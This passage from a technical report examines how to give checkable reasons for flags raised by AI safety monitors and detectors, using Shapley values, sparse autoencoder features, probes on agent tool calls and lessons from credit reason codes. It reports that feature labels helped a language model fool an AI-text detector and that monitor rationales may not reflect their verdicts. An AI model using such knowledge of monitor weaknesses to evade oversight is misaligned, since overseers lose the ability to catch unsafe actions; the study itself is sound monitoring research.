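The formula stops working when features interact. Suppose the monitor also adds 2.0 × credentials × network call, because an outbound call is more worrying when the agent has just handled credentials. This term comes to 1.44 in the flagged case and 0.06 in a baseline case with average values. The difference of 1.38 comes from the two features jointly, so someone has to decide how to split it between them.

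One solution is to switch the features from their baseline values to the flagged case's values one at a time, and average each feature's effect over the possible orders. If credentials switch first, while the network call is still at 0.3, the term rises by 2.0 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48. If they switch second, after the network call has risen to 0.8, the term rises by 2.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28. The credentials' share is the average, 0.88. The same calculation gives the network call 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full 1.38.

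This average over orders is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. With K features, the value of feature k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out k. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score of a mixed case that takes the features in S from the flagged case and the rest from the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before k.

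Nair and colleagues propose this version, called baseline Shapley, for explaining refused loans. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank Wells Fargo, which employed Nair and colleagues, later applied for a patent on it. For a linear score, switching a feature changes the score by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are switched, so the Shapley value equals the result of the contribution formula. For other scores, the Shapley values still add up exactly to the difference from the baseline. Nair and colleagues argue that methods that fit a simple linear model around the refused applicant, by contrast, fail when the baseline is too far from the applicant for that model to fit.

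The main drawback is the amount of computation. An exact calculation for K features takes 2ᴷ evaluations of the score, which Nair and colleagues consider practical for up to about 20 features, or roughly a million evaluations. A non-linear probe that uses thousands of activation dimensions is far beyond this limit, so a company would have to combine the dimensions into a few groups or estimate the values from a sample of feature orderings.

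Splitting joint effects can also push an important factor down the list. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and heavy card use, which together add 4 points to the risk score, though neither adds anything by itself. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values for credit history and card use are 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting just the card use figure would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

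Ranking each factor by the effect of replacing it alone would solve this problem but create another, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, replacing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. A linear monitor avoids both problems because a feature's contribution always equals the effect of replacing it alone.

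### How much the baseline matters for complex models

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, start from SHAP, a widely used method that computes Shapley values against a set of background cases, usually the training data or a sample of it. They argue that this background can help developers but mislead a rejected loan applicant. The applicant might learn that their income counted in their favour compared with typical people, when they want to know why similar people got the loan.

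Counterfactual SHAP uses the 100 accepted cases most similar to the applicant as the background. It also adds an arrow to each feature showing whether the applicant's value is higher or lower than in those cases. Explanations of a non-linear model need the arrows because the same feature may have to go up for one applicant and down for another. In a linear monitor, the sign of the weight determines the direction, but a notice should still say "no sign of authorisation" rather than just "authorisation".

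On three public datasets, counterfactual SHAP did better than the usual backgrounds at pointing to changes that would reverse the model's decision. But Albini and colleagues designed both the method and the measure around this goal. The result supports using similar accepted cases as a baseline when advising people on what to change, but it provides little evidence about whether that baseline helps people find errors.

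In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often the choice of baseline changes the main reason. They simulated credit records so that they knew every applicant's true risk, and trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed.

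They first compared each applicant with 50 people drawn at random from all those who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 from that group who were most similar to the applicant according to the model's trees. This switch changed the main reason for 32% of applicants, while replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. At least in this simulation, the choice of baseline mattered much more than the model's errors. Since both sets of 50 had narrowly passed, telling lenders to compare applicants with people just above the cut-off doesn't determine which reason lenders should give.

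One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit on their cards. The randomly chosen group had fewer late payments and used the same share of their credit on average. When the applicant was compared with this group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76 (other factors partly offset them), and card use contributed −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit. In that comparison, card use became the main reason, at 1.14, and late payments fell to 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was especially large.

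The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, but the age of their credit file counted against them by 0.40 in the comparison with the random group. The explanation was accurate, because the simulated risk formula is designed to treat newer files as less risky when card use is high, but few applicants would accept it as a reason. Nair and colleagues would prevent such cases by constraining the model to follow known relationships, for example that a longer credit history never increases the predicted risk. In a linear monitor with named features, an engineer can check this by reading the signs of the weights.

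Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a factor's contribution to the score from the evidence it provides about risk. Suppose 10% of applicants with a certain record default, but 20% of those who also share this applicant's pattern of card use do. The odds of default are 2.25 times as high in the second group, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.81, measures the evidence card use adds to the rest of the record. If two features duplicate each other, each adds nothing once the other is known, although a model may give both large contributions. Sudjianto and Burakov say this measure can't serve as a reason for a refusal because it doesn't explain the score. But it may be closer to what a monitor's reviewer wants to know, which is how much more likely the case is to be bad given that credentials were involved.

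### Grouping features

Baseline Shapley scores cases that mix feature values from two records, and some of these mixtures are impossible. For example, the share of credit that someone uses is their balance divided by their limit, so taking the balance from one person and the share from another produces a record that nobody could have. Similarly, a mixed case for a monitor might contain three uploaded files but no network calls. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid the problem within a group of related features by switching the whole group at once, and Nair and colleagues recommend the same for strongly correlated features.

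Grouping also keeps a list of reasons from repeating itself. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated credit card customers and explained the refusal of an applicant with several overdue accounts. When they treated every feature separately, the two largest contributions were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (1.85) and the total amount overdue (1.71). A notice listing the top two reasons would have included late payment twice and left out the applicant's short credit history. When they grouped the features, late payment contributed 4.48 and credit history came second with 1.79.

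The separate values for the three measures of late payment add up to 4.55, slightly more than the group's value. For the two measures of debt, the separate values add up to −0.17 while the group's value is −0.33, a larger gap that isn't due to rounding.

When a monitor is non-linear, grouping features can change how many points each one gets. Suppose a monitor adds 3 points only if an agent reads credentials, encodes them and sends them out. We start from a baseline with none of these steps and switch them on one at a time, in every possible order. The points appear only when the last step is switched on, and each step comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1 point. If we combine reading and encoding into a single feature called "handling of credentials", there are only two features to switch on, and each comes last half the time. The combined feature then gets 1.5 points, although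 reading and encoding got 2 between them when they were separate, and sending goes up from 1 to 1.5.

Adding up the values of single features always gives the same result as computing one value for the group if the score is linear or if features interact only in pairs. Otherwise, a company has to choose its groups before it computes the values. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the single-feature values from standard software can't, in general, be added up afterwards.

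But grouping makes the reasons less specific. A large contribution from card borrowing doesn't show whether the applicant's balance was too high or their limit too low, and "handling of credentials" leaves an agent's user to guess which step was the problem. The company would still have to examine the individual features in the group to give a reason that someone could check.

### Taking a safety probe apart

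Jiao and Anderson applied the contribution formula to a real linear probe, which reads 2,560 activation dimensions from a middle layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. They used pairs of transcripts, one safe and one unsafe, with the safe one as the baseline.

Thirty pairs covered unsafe tool use, and the two transcripts in each pair differed only in the tool's description. Another 258 pairs covered harmful content. In one, a user asked how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use, and the agent refused in one transcript and gave instructions in the other. The probe was not trained on either set, and its training labels only distinguished safe from unsafe, without specifying the kind of risk.

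Jiao and Anderson averaged the contributions over each set of pairs and counted how many dimensions, starting with the largest contributors, were needed to reach half of the score difference. Unsafe tool use took 23 dimensions and harmful content took 16, less than 1% of all dimensions in each case. The 23 dimensions for tool use accounted for 10.9% of the score difference for harmful content, and the 16 for harmful content accounted for 0.7% of the difference for tool use. So the probe mostly relies on separate dimensions for the two kinds of risk, even though nobody trained it to tell them apart.

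This concentration makes the probe easier to explain than its size suggests. But contributions can be negative, so the remaining 2,500 or so dimensions may include large contributions that partly cancel out. The figures are also averages, and the score for a single transcript may be spread over many more dimensions. Even 23 dimensions are far more than the four reasons the CFPB thinks an applicant can use, and those 23 account for only half of the difference.

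Because the probe is linear, a company could add up the contributions within each set of dimensions and show a reviewer one subtotal for tool use and another for harmful content. Both subtotals would be exact, and together they could indicate which kind of risk had raised the score, though less clearly because harmful content also moves the tool-use dimensions a little. Someone would have to work out what the individual dimensions mean before the company could give the user a more specific reason.

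In real use, a flagged transcript also has no matching safe transcript to compare it with. Jiao and Anderson could compare each unsafe transcript with a safe one that matched it in nearly everything else, or at least in its setting and the user's request. A company that flags a customer's session would have to compare it with average traffic or with near misses, which differ from it in topic, length and much else. The dimensions that track those differences could then rank highest.

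## Naming features so that a person can check them

A linear probe's contributions are exact, but nobody can check a reason like "dimension 1,407 contributed 0.3", because the same dimension can be high on unrelated texts. To give reasons that people can check, a company has to compute the score from named features, or at least translate the score into them.

### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given token. It computes the features f from the activations h as

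f = σ(Wh + a)

where W and a are learned and σ replaces low values with zero. A second set of weights then reconstructs the activations from the features. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so the SAE has to describe each token with only a few features. Many of them come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as passwords.

The features are named later, when an engineer collects texts on which a feature fires, meaning that its value is above zero, and a language model describes what those texts have in common. If a linear classifier takes these features as inputs, the contribution formula applies to it exactly, and each contribution has a label. Zero is also a more sensible baseline for a feature than for a raw activation dimension, because a feature with a value of zero didn't fire.

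Alternatively, a company can keep a probe on the raw activations and use the SAE only to translate its score. The activations equal the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e:

h = Σ fⱼdⱼ + c + e

Here dⱼ is the direction that feature j adds to the reconstruction, and c is a constant. A probe with weights w and intercept b therefore has the score

w·h + b = Σ fⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·e + (w·c + b)

Feature j gets the weight w·dⱼ, and the monitor's score stays the same, so it loses no accuracy. But the term w·e has no name. If a case scores 1.5 points above the baseline and the named features account for 1.1, the remaining 0.4 comes from w·e and could be larger than the contribution of any single named feature.

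### A text detector with named features

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear classifier built on SAE features to detect AI-written text. A student whose essay the classifier flags needs the same kind of explanation as someone flagged by a safety monitor.

They used SAEs on four layers of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer. For each document, they recorded each feature's highest value on any token. To label a feature, they grouped documents by how strongly it fired, including a group where it didn't fire at all. They then gave a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ten short excerpts from across the groups, with the relevant words marked, and had it describe the feature in at most 20 words.

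To score the label, they gave the same model the description and 50 excerpts and asked it to guess which group each came from. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true groups, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means the label didn't help. In their main tests, they trained the classifier only on features that scored at least 0.7.

They compared three versions of this classifier with a classifier that uses grammar and punctuation, and with a copy of Gemma fine-tuned as a detector, whose decisions nobody can interpret. The figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100, as macro-F1 does.

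| Detector | Texts similar to the training data | Less similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Named features from the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| Named features from ordinary Gemma, with SAEs tuned for this task | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Named features from ordinary Gemma, with published SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 77.9 | 72.0 |

On familiar texts, using named features lowered the score by one to nine points. On less similar texts, the best readable version scored 17 points higher than the fine-tuned model. The baselines didn't include a linear probe on ordinary Gemma's activations, which might have done equally well on new texts, so this result doesn't show that SAE features are better than raw activations. In one version, which used the published SAEs, discarding badly labelled features lowered the F1 score on less similar texts from 88.9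 to 80.9.

The interface shows the verdict next to the text, along with the features that counted most towards "AI" and towards "human". Each feature has a card showing its label, the label's score, its contribution, and how often it occurred in the human and AI training texts. The interface highlights the words that activated each feature, using a darker shade for stronger activation. Hovering over a card hides the highlights of all other features.

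A writer can easily check some of these labels. In a test on academic peer reviews, one feature that counted as evidence of AI was "the word 'thorough'", which occurred in 79,708 AI-written reviews and 9,606 human ones. Another label that passed the 0.7 filter, "words and phrases that contribute to a descriptive or observational narrative style", is harder to check. The label score measures how well a language model can predict where a feature fires, so a label can score well even if no reader could dispute it. The lists are also long. After filtering, an average document had between 42 and 107 active features with some weight in the classifier, depending on the version.

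Dugan and colleagues also tested the labels by asking Gemini to remove one named feature at a time without changing the rest of the text. If the labels were perfect, each edit would change the score by that feature's contribution. The correlation between the actual change and the feature's contribution was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general texts, where many features responded to things an editor can rarely remove, such as full stops.

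The labels were accurate enough to help someone evade the detector. When Gemini only tried to make AI-written text sound more human, it fooled the readable detectors at most 8.7% of the time. When it received the list of active features and could revise the text up to three times, it fooled two of the three peer-review detectors on 60% and 97% of texts. It fooled the third on only 22%, because that detector's evidence was spread over about 150 features and the list covered only the largest.

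### The accuracy cost in a monitor for agents

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested readable features on a task closer to safety monitoring. Just before an agent acts, one probe predicts whether it needs a tool, and another predicts whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. For example, looking something up is low-risk, while sending an email or running a shell command is high-risk. For each of two open models, they trained both probes once on raw activations and once on SAE features.

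| Accuracy on held-out steps | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Risk level, Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 90.3% |

The burden on a reviewer can be greater than one would expect from these figures. With GPT-OSS, 8 of the raw probe's 72 high-risk warnings were wrong, compared with 20 of the SAE probe's 69. The raw probe gave false warnings on about 0.9% of the less risky calls and caught 77% of the truly high-risk ones, while the SAE probe gave false warnings on about 2.2% and caught 71%. If one call in 1,000 were high-risk, a reviewer would have to read about 13 of the raw probe's warnings to find a correct one, but about 32 of the SAE probe's.

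Without retraining, the raw probes did better on a different benchmark in three of four comparisons, and the SAE probe did better in one. Tatsat and Shater accept that raw probes generally predict better, but they prefer SAE features because an auditor can inspect them after something goes wrong.

How much an auditor would learn from the named features depends on the model. Gemma's five most important features for risk all concerned passwords or logging in, which is a plausible reason to call an action risky. GPT-OSS's top five included "password generation / programming" but also "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". Removing ten features from the GPT-OSS probe that predicts whether a tool is needed reversed four of ten decisions, whereas removing 200 from the Gemma probe reversed only one. Ten decisions is a small sample, but the results suggest that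 a short list of features could explain one monitor's decisions fairly well and leave out most of what determines another's.

In most other comparisons, SAE features also predict no better than raw activations, although the size of the gap varies. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested both on eight datasets with Gemma 2 2B. SAE features never did better, but they were only about one percentage point behind on average. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features are known. Probes on raw activations detected these features with an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) found that a probe for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was less accurate on SAE features but easier to read, because it put large weights on a few features and almost no weight on the rest.

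SAE features do sometimes work better than other methods. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small networks to label the topic of each token as a model writes. Networks that used raw activations had to be several times larger to perform as well as those that used SAE features. Mallagundla and Patel also cite a system at Rakuten that detects personal data, in which SAE probes trained on artificial examples worked better on real traffic than other probes did.

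A company might want to raise flags with the more accurate raw probe and take the reasons from an SAE classifier trained on the same cases. The reasons would then explain the classifier's score rather than the probe's, and sometimes the classifier wouldn't have raised the flag at all. The CFPB warned lenders about this problem with approximate explanations. Translating the raw probe's own score into named features avoids this, but leaves part of the score without a named feature to explain it.

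### How labels go wrong

The usual way to label a feature is to look at the texts on which it fires most strongly, as Tatsat and Shater did. Such a label may not fit weaker cases, where the feature can respond to something else, even though a weak response may be enough to push a case over the threshold. Dugan and colleagues reduced this problem by including weaker examples, but their labels still tended to be too broad. In their example, a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", but the label "Tom" gets a perfect score if "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data. In an informal check, about half of their labels matched their features almost exactly, and the other half were too broad to some degree.

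If a feature's label is too broad, it may accurately describe a flagged person's case without identifying what raised the score. Suppose a feature labelled "requests for network access" fires only on one command. A user who changes how they ask for access will keep getting flagged, and a reviewer who sees that the request was harmless may never look at the command.

A feature can also fail to fire on cases that its label covers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fired, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor new texts do not explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to trigger the feature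 as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples.

That makes about 6% of well-labelled features unreliable, but the share among all features may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude most of their initial 10,000 features, leaving mainly simpler ones. They found that larger SAEs, which have more specific features, miss more cases on average. One known cause is that a general feature can stop firing when a more specific one fires instead, so a "mathematics" feature may not fire on algebra. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from a missing label that the thing it describes was absent.

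Several features can also share one meaning, as Gemma's password features do. They would fill a notice with near-identical reasons unless the company grouped them, which requires someone to decide which labels mean the same thing.

Testing and revising labels improves them. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each label on texts that should make the feature fire and on similar texts that should not. An AI agent then revised the labels that failed. On 100 features, the combined score rose from 82.1 to 91.4 out of 100. The process used about 760,000 language-model tokens per feature, which would be practical for a monitor with a hundred features but much less so for every feature in an SAE.

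Liu and colleagues also found that what makes a feature fire often differs from what the feature makes the model write. For example, a feature might fire on words about cats but make the model more likely to write "cute". The two differed for 70.7% of the features they could describe reliably. The labels in a monitor's reasons need to describe what makes each feature fire, because the monitor's score depends on when the feature fires.

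Bad labels can also distort research that treats them as correct. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reviewed 100 cases in which a model's description of a feature had received the lowest score. In 43.5% of them, the original automatic label was at fault. The review covered only the lowest-scoring cases, so this isn't the error rate of labels in general.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that works well can fail when the data change, which is likely when attackers try new methods. Retraining the SAE can also replace the features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs several times on the same models with different random starting points. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the language model had no match in another run. They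 traced this to a few extremely large activations, which each SAE rebuilt from a different set of features. The two Gemma 2 models they tested were much less affected, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurring. A company that retrains its SAE may have to label its features again, and users flagged for the same behaviour before and after the retraining could get different reasons.

### Starting with readable features

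Engineers can avoid labelling features if they choose them first. The simplest features are rules, such as whether a command touched a certain folder. Rules are easy to check but crude. For example, the text-pattern guard in *StepShield* flagged most harmless cases.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a more flexible set of features. They studied how people and language models decide whether a text is unsafe, but their method would also work as a monitor. A language model went through a safety dataset and listed words and phrases relevant to safety. After merging similar ones, they had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". For each text, they kept the concepts closest to it in meaning, about ten on average. They then trained a simple model to predict the safety verdict from these concepts. Its predictions matched the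 verdicts of language-model judges more than 80% of the time.

The concepts are factual, so a concept records that a text mentions a weapon but not whether the mention is harmful. In one version of the model, every weight is zero or positive, so only something present in the text can count against it. This makes each reason easy to state. The approval feature in the toy monitor would break this rule, because the absence of approval raises the score. An engineer could replace it with a feature for acting without approval.

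These concepts can still be wrong, because a program assigned them by similarity. A text about hunting regulations could be given the concept "ammunition" even if it never mentions ammunition. But its author could see the mistake by rereading it, without knowing anything about the model's activations.

Another option is to have a language model answer a fixed list of yes/no questions and add up the weighted answers. The flagged person can also answer a question like "Did the agent open a file that contains login credentials?", and the answer can be checked against the agent's log. This method requires a language-model call for every case, and the engineers have to think of the right questions in advance, whereas a probe may pick up a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

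Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, built a similar system for moderating Reddit comments. Five small language models, each trained on one type of rule violation such as incivility or spam, vote on whether to remove a comment, and the system adds up their weighted votes. On 30 communities it hadn't seen before, it reached an F1 of 0.67 out of 1. A moderator can see exactly how each vote affected the result. But the weights change from comment to comment, and the classifier that sets them identified the type of violation correctly only 62% of the time in one test. The incivility model's vote also doesn't show which words were uncivil.

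### Written rationales

A language-model monitor, such as the one OpenAI runs on its coding agents, can write down why it flagged a case. It can cite a particular command, explain why it matters and mention the context, which a list of labels does badly. But nothing in the model's computation guarantees that the rationale reflects how it reached the verdict, so the model may write a plausible justification that had little to do with its decision.

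Oesterling and colleagues inferred each judge's criteria from its verdicts instead of asking for its reasons, because the reasons it gave might be inaccurate. They point out that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and that researchers have similar doubts about language models.

A common way to test a model's reasoning is to add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't say so, researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this test is too strict, because reasoning can reflect how the model reached its answer without mentioning the hint. The test is also imprecise, since a language model judging whether the reasoning credited the hint agreed with human annotators in 80 of 100 cases.

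An omission from a rationale can make a flag harder to contest, even if the rest of the rationale is faithful. Suppose a monitor flags a request partly because the user wrote in Russian, but the rationale mentions only the request's technical content. The user would not know to object to the role of language, which may have decided the case.

Goyal and colleagues combined the two approaches. After their system reached a decision, GPT-4o turned the votes and weights into an explanation for moderators. The researchers checked the explanations by hand and found that they reliably matched the record of the decision. Such an explanation is easier to check than an ordinary rationale because the votes exist separately from the text that describes them.

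A rationale can be useful even when it doesn't reflect what caused the verdict. If it describes the agent deleting a backup and the log shows that the agent didn't, the user has good grounds for a review. But correcting this error may not change the verdict, so the reviewer should correct the record and run the monitor again.

### The comparison with credit reason codes

A credit reason code refers to a recorded fact, such as a late payment. If the applicant uses a bank statement to show that the payment arrived on time, the reason is false and the lender has to correct the file.

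An explanation that uses an SAE feature can fail in more ways, since the feature may have fired on the wrong thing or the label may misdescribe it. Highlighting helps with both problems because the person can compare the label with the marked words. But a flag can be wrong even when the label is correct. A student whose essay contains the word "thorough" can't deny that it's there, and can only argue that people write it too. The counts in Dugan and colleagues' interface support that argument by showing that thousands of human reviews contained the word. A credit notice gives no such counts, but an applicant can contest a false late payment without them.

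A company could bring its reasons closer to reason codes by keeping the SAE fixed, testing each label in both directions, and linking each feature to a record wherever one exists. For example, it could link a feature for login credentials to the command in the agent's log. Features such as "narrative style" have no record that could confirm or refute them. If the company left these features out of its notices but kept them in the score, its reasons would be incomplete, so it would have to remove them from the monitor and accept any loss of accuracy.

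## Testing whether the stated reasons are sound

A company can compute a feature's contribution exactly, label the feature correctly, and still give a reason that has nothing to do with danger. A list of contributions supports the claim that these factors account for the score, which is true by arithmetic for a linear monitor. It doesn't show that the factors are evidence of danger, though readers will usually assume it does.

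### A top reason that is pure noise

Suppose a monitor counts how often login credentials appear in an agent's session. Some of the mentions come from misuse (s), and the rest come from a routine backup job that prints credential names in its log (n). The monitor also has a feature that counts only the backup job's messages. If we measure everything relative to the average session, the two features are

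x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

The best possible score is x₁ − x₂, because it equals s exactly. Training therefore gives the backup count a weight of −1, even though the backup job is unrelated to misuse.

In a session with some misuse (s = 1) on a day when the backup job was unusually quiet (n = −2), the features are x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2. Their contributions are −1 and +2, which add up to the correct score of 1. The top reason for the flag is "few messages from the backup job", and credential mentions, the only feature affected by misuse, appear to count in the agent's favour.

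Statisticians call a feature like the backup count a suppressor variable. By itself it carries no information about the danger, but it improves the score by cancelling noise in another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same effect in brain recordings, where one channel picks up a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat.

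A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the classifier should detect, and the other only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between its output and the condition to 0.92.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that suppressors are common in real data. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model will use age to adjust the reading. They warn that a model may likewise put a large weight on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to remove that attribute's influence on other features. A monitor might give weight to a user writing in Russian to correct for a keyword feature that fires too often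 on Russian text. An auditor who saw only the weight could mistake this correction for discrimination.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that a feature should count as important only if it has a genuine statistical relationship with the thing the model predicts. This rule is good for reasons that a reviewer will treat as evidence, but bad for appeals. If the backup count in the example should have been recorded as 0, correcting it would lower the score from 1 to −1 and remove the flag, but the user can only find the error if the company discloses the count. Credit law similarly makes lenders disclose "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see its relevance.

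The company could avoid the conflict by giving the two features as one reason, such as "more credential mentions than the backup job explains". Their joint contribution is exactly 1, and the wording no longer makes a quiet backup job sound suspicious. But an engineer can write that reason only by knowing how the two features are related, and nobody is likely to know this for thousands of activation dimensions.

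### Haufe's correction

Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper also gives a way to find out which features carry the signal. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, Σₓ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

a = Σₓw / Var(z)

The result, a, is the activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the score, divided by the score's variance, so a company can compute the pattern from a sample of cases without building the whole matrix.

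In the backup example, let V be the variance of s and N the variance of n. The covariance matrix has V + N and N in its first row, and N and N in its second. Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives V + N − N = V for credential mentions and N − N = 0 for the backup count. Dividing both by the score's variance, which is also V, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only credential mentions carry the signal.

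Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of three linear classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, while the corrected patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. One classifier was trained to use few channels but still put weight on channels with no signal, so choosing a short list of features doesn't remove suppressors.

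However, the corrected entries no longer explain the score of a particular case. If we multiply the pattern (1, 0) by the feature values in the flagged session, we get −1, although the score was +1. The pattern describes how features and scores vary together across many cases, so we cannot derive each feature's contribution to a single score from it.

It can also point to a feature that the monitor doesn't use. Suppose a separate security tool raises more alerts when credentials are misused, and the monitor gives those alerts a weight of zero. The alerts still rise and fall with the score, so they get a positive entry in the pattern. If the company named them as a reason, it would be citing something that didn't contribute to the flag.

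The sign of an entry can depend on things like how the researchers coded the labels, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the correction but interprets only the size of the entries. The pattern also describes the monitor's score rather than the danger itself, so if the monitor has learned the wrong thing, the pattern will reflect that. The pattern works best as a check on contributions. If a feature has a large contribution but a pattern entry near zero, the company shouldn't present that feature as evidence.

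### Equally accurate monitors with different reasons

Correlated features cause another problem when they carry the same information. Suppose that whenever an agent opens a credential file, it also prints the credentials. Training can put all the weight on opening, all of it on printing, or some on each, and the scores will be the same. Here are the contributions from three such monitors in a case with both signs and some encoded commands:

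| Contribution | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a credential file | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Printed credentials | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Encoded commands | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Each of the three monitors has a different top reason, and all three lists are exact. The monitors make the same decisions, so we can't use accuracy to choose the best one.

In practice, two features are rarely perfect duplicates, so the data favour one set of weights, but only slightly. In an ordinary least-squares fit with two features, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is about 5 when the correlation is 0.9 and about 50 when it is 0.99. A small change in the training examples can then move much of the weight from one feature to the other.

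Haufe and colleagues saw such instability in their simulation, where the weights varied much more between datasets than the patterns did, partly because each dataset had a different noise structure. But they also report that real recordings from the same person in the same session often produce considerably different weights, while the patterns remain fairly stable.

Common training methods hide the problem without solving it. A penalty on the squared weights tends to split the weight between duplicate factors, as in monitor B, so both can rank below a less important factor. A penalty on the absolute weights tends to keep one duplicate and drop the other, so the reasons look tidy even though the choice of which duplicate to keep is nearly arbitrary.

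Grouping works better here. "Handling of credentials" contributes 2.0 in all three monitors and always ranks first.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

Contributions are one of several ways to explain a score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared most about whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

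Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that appear in both of two explanations, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. They compared six popular explanation methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

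The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, which is a linear model, though generally no more than they did about neural networks. They disagree because they compute different things, which doesn't undermine the claim that a linear monitor's contributions are exact. For a linear score, the gradient method returns the weight wᵢ, "gradient times input" returns wᵢxᵢ, and integrated gradients returns wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the contribution formula. A feature with a large weight and a value near the baseline rᵢ will rank high under the gradient method and low under integrated gradients. All three results are correct, but only integrated gradients explains how this case differs from the baseline.

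The results fit this account. On the defendant data, gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients across models and measures, and the plain gradient disagreed strongly with both. For a linear score, gradient times input is identical to integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

For non-linear models there is often no such simple way to reconcile the methods, and practitioners don't seem to have one. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

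*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. A company would then not have to explain why two of its tools gave different reasons, but agreement isn't evidence that the reasons are sound. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list eleven widely used methods and measures, including SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations, that can give credit to suppressors, so they could all agree that the quiet backup job was the main reason for the flag.

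### What attributions can't reveal about non-linear monitors

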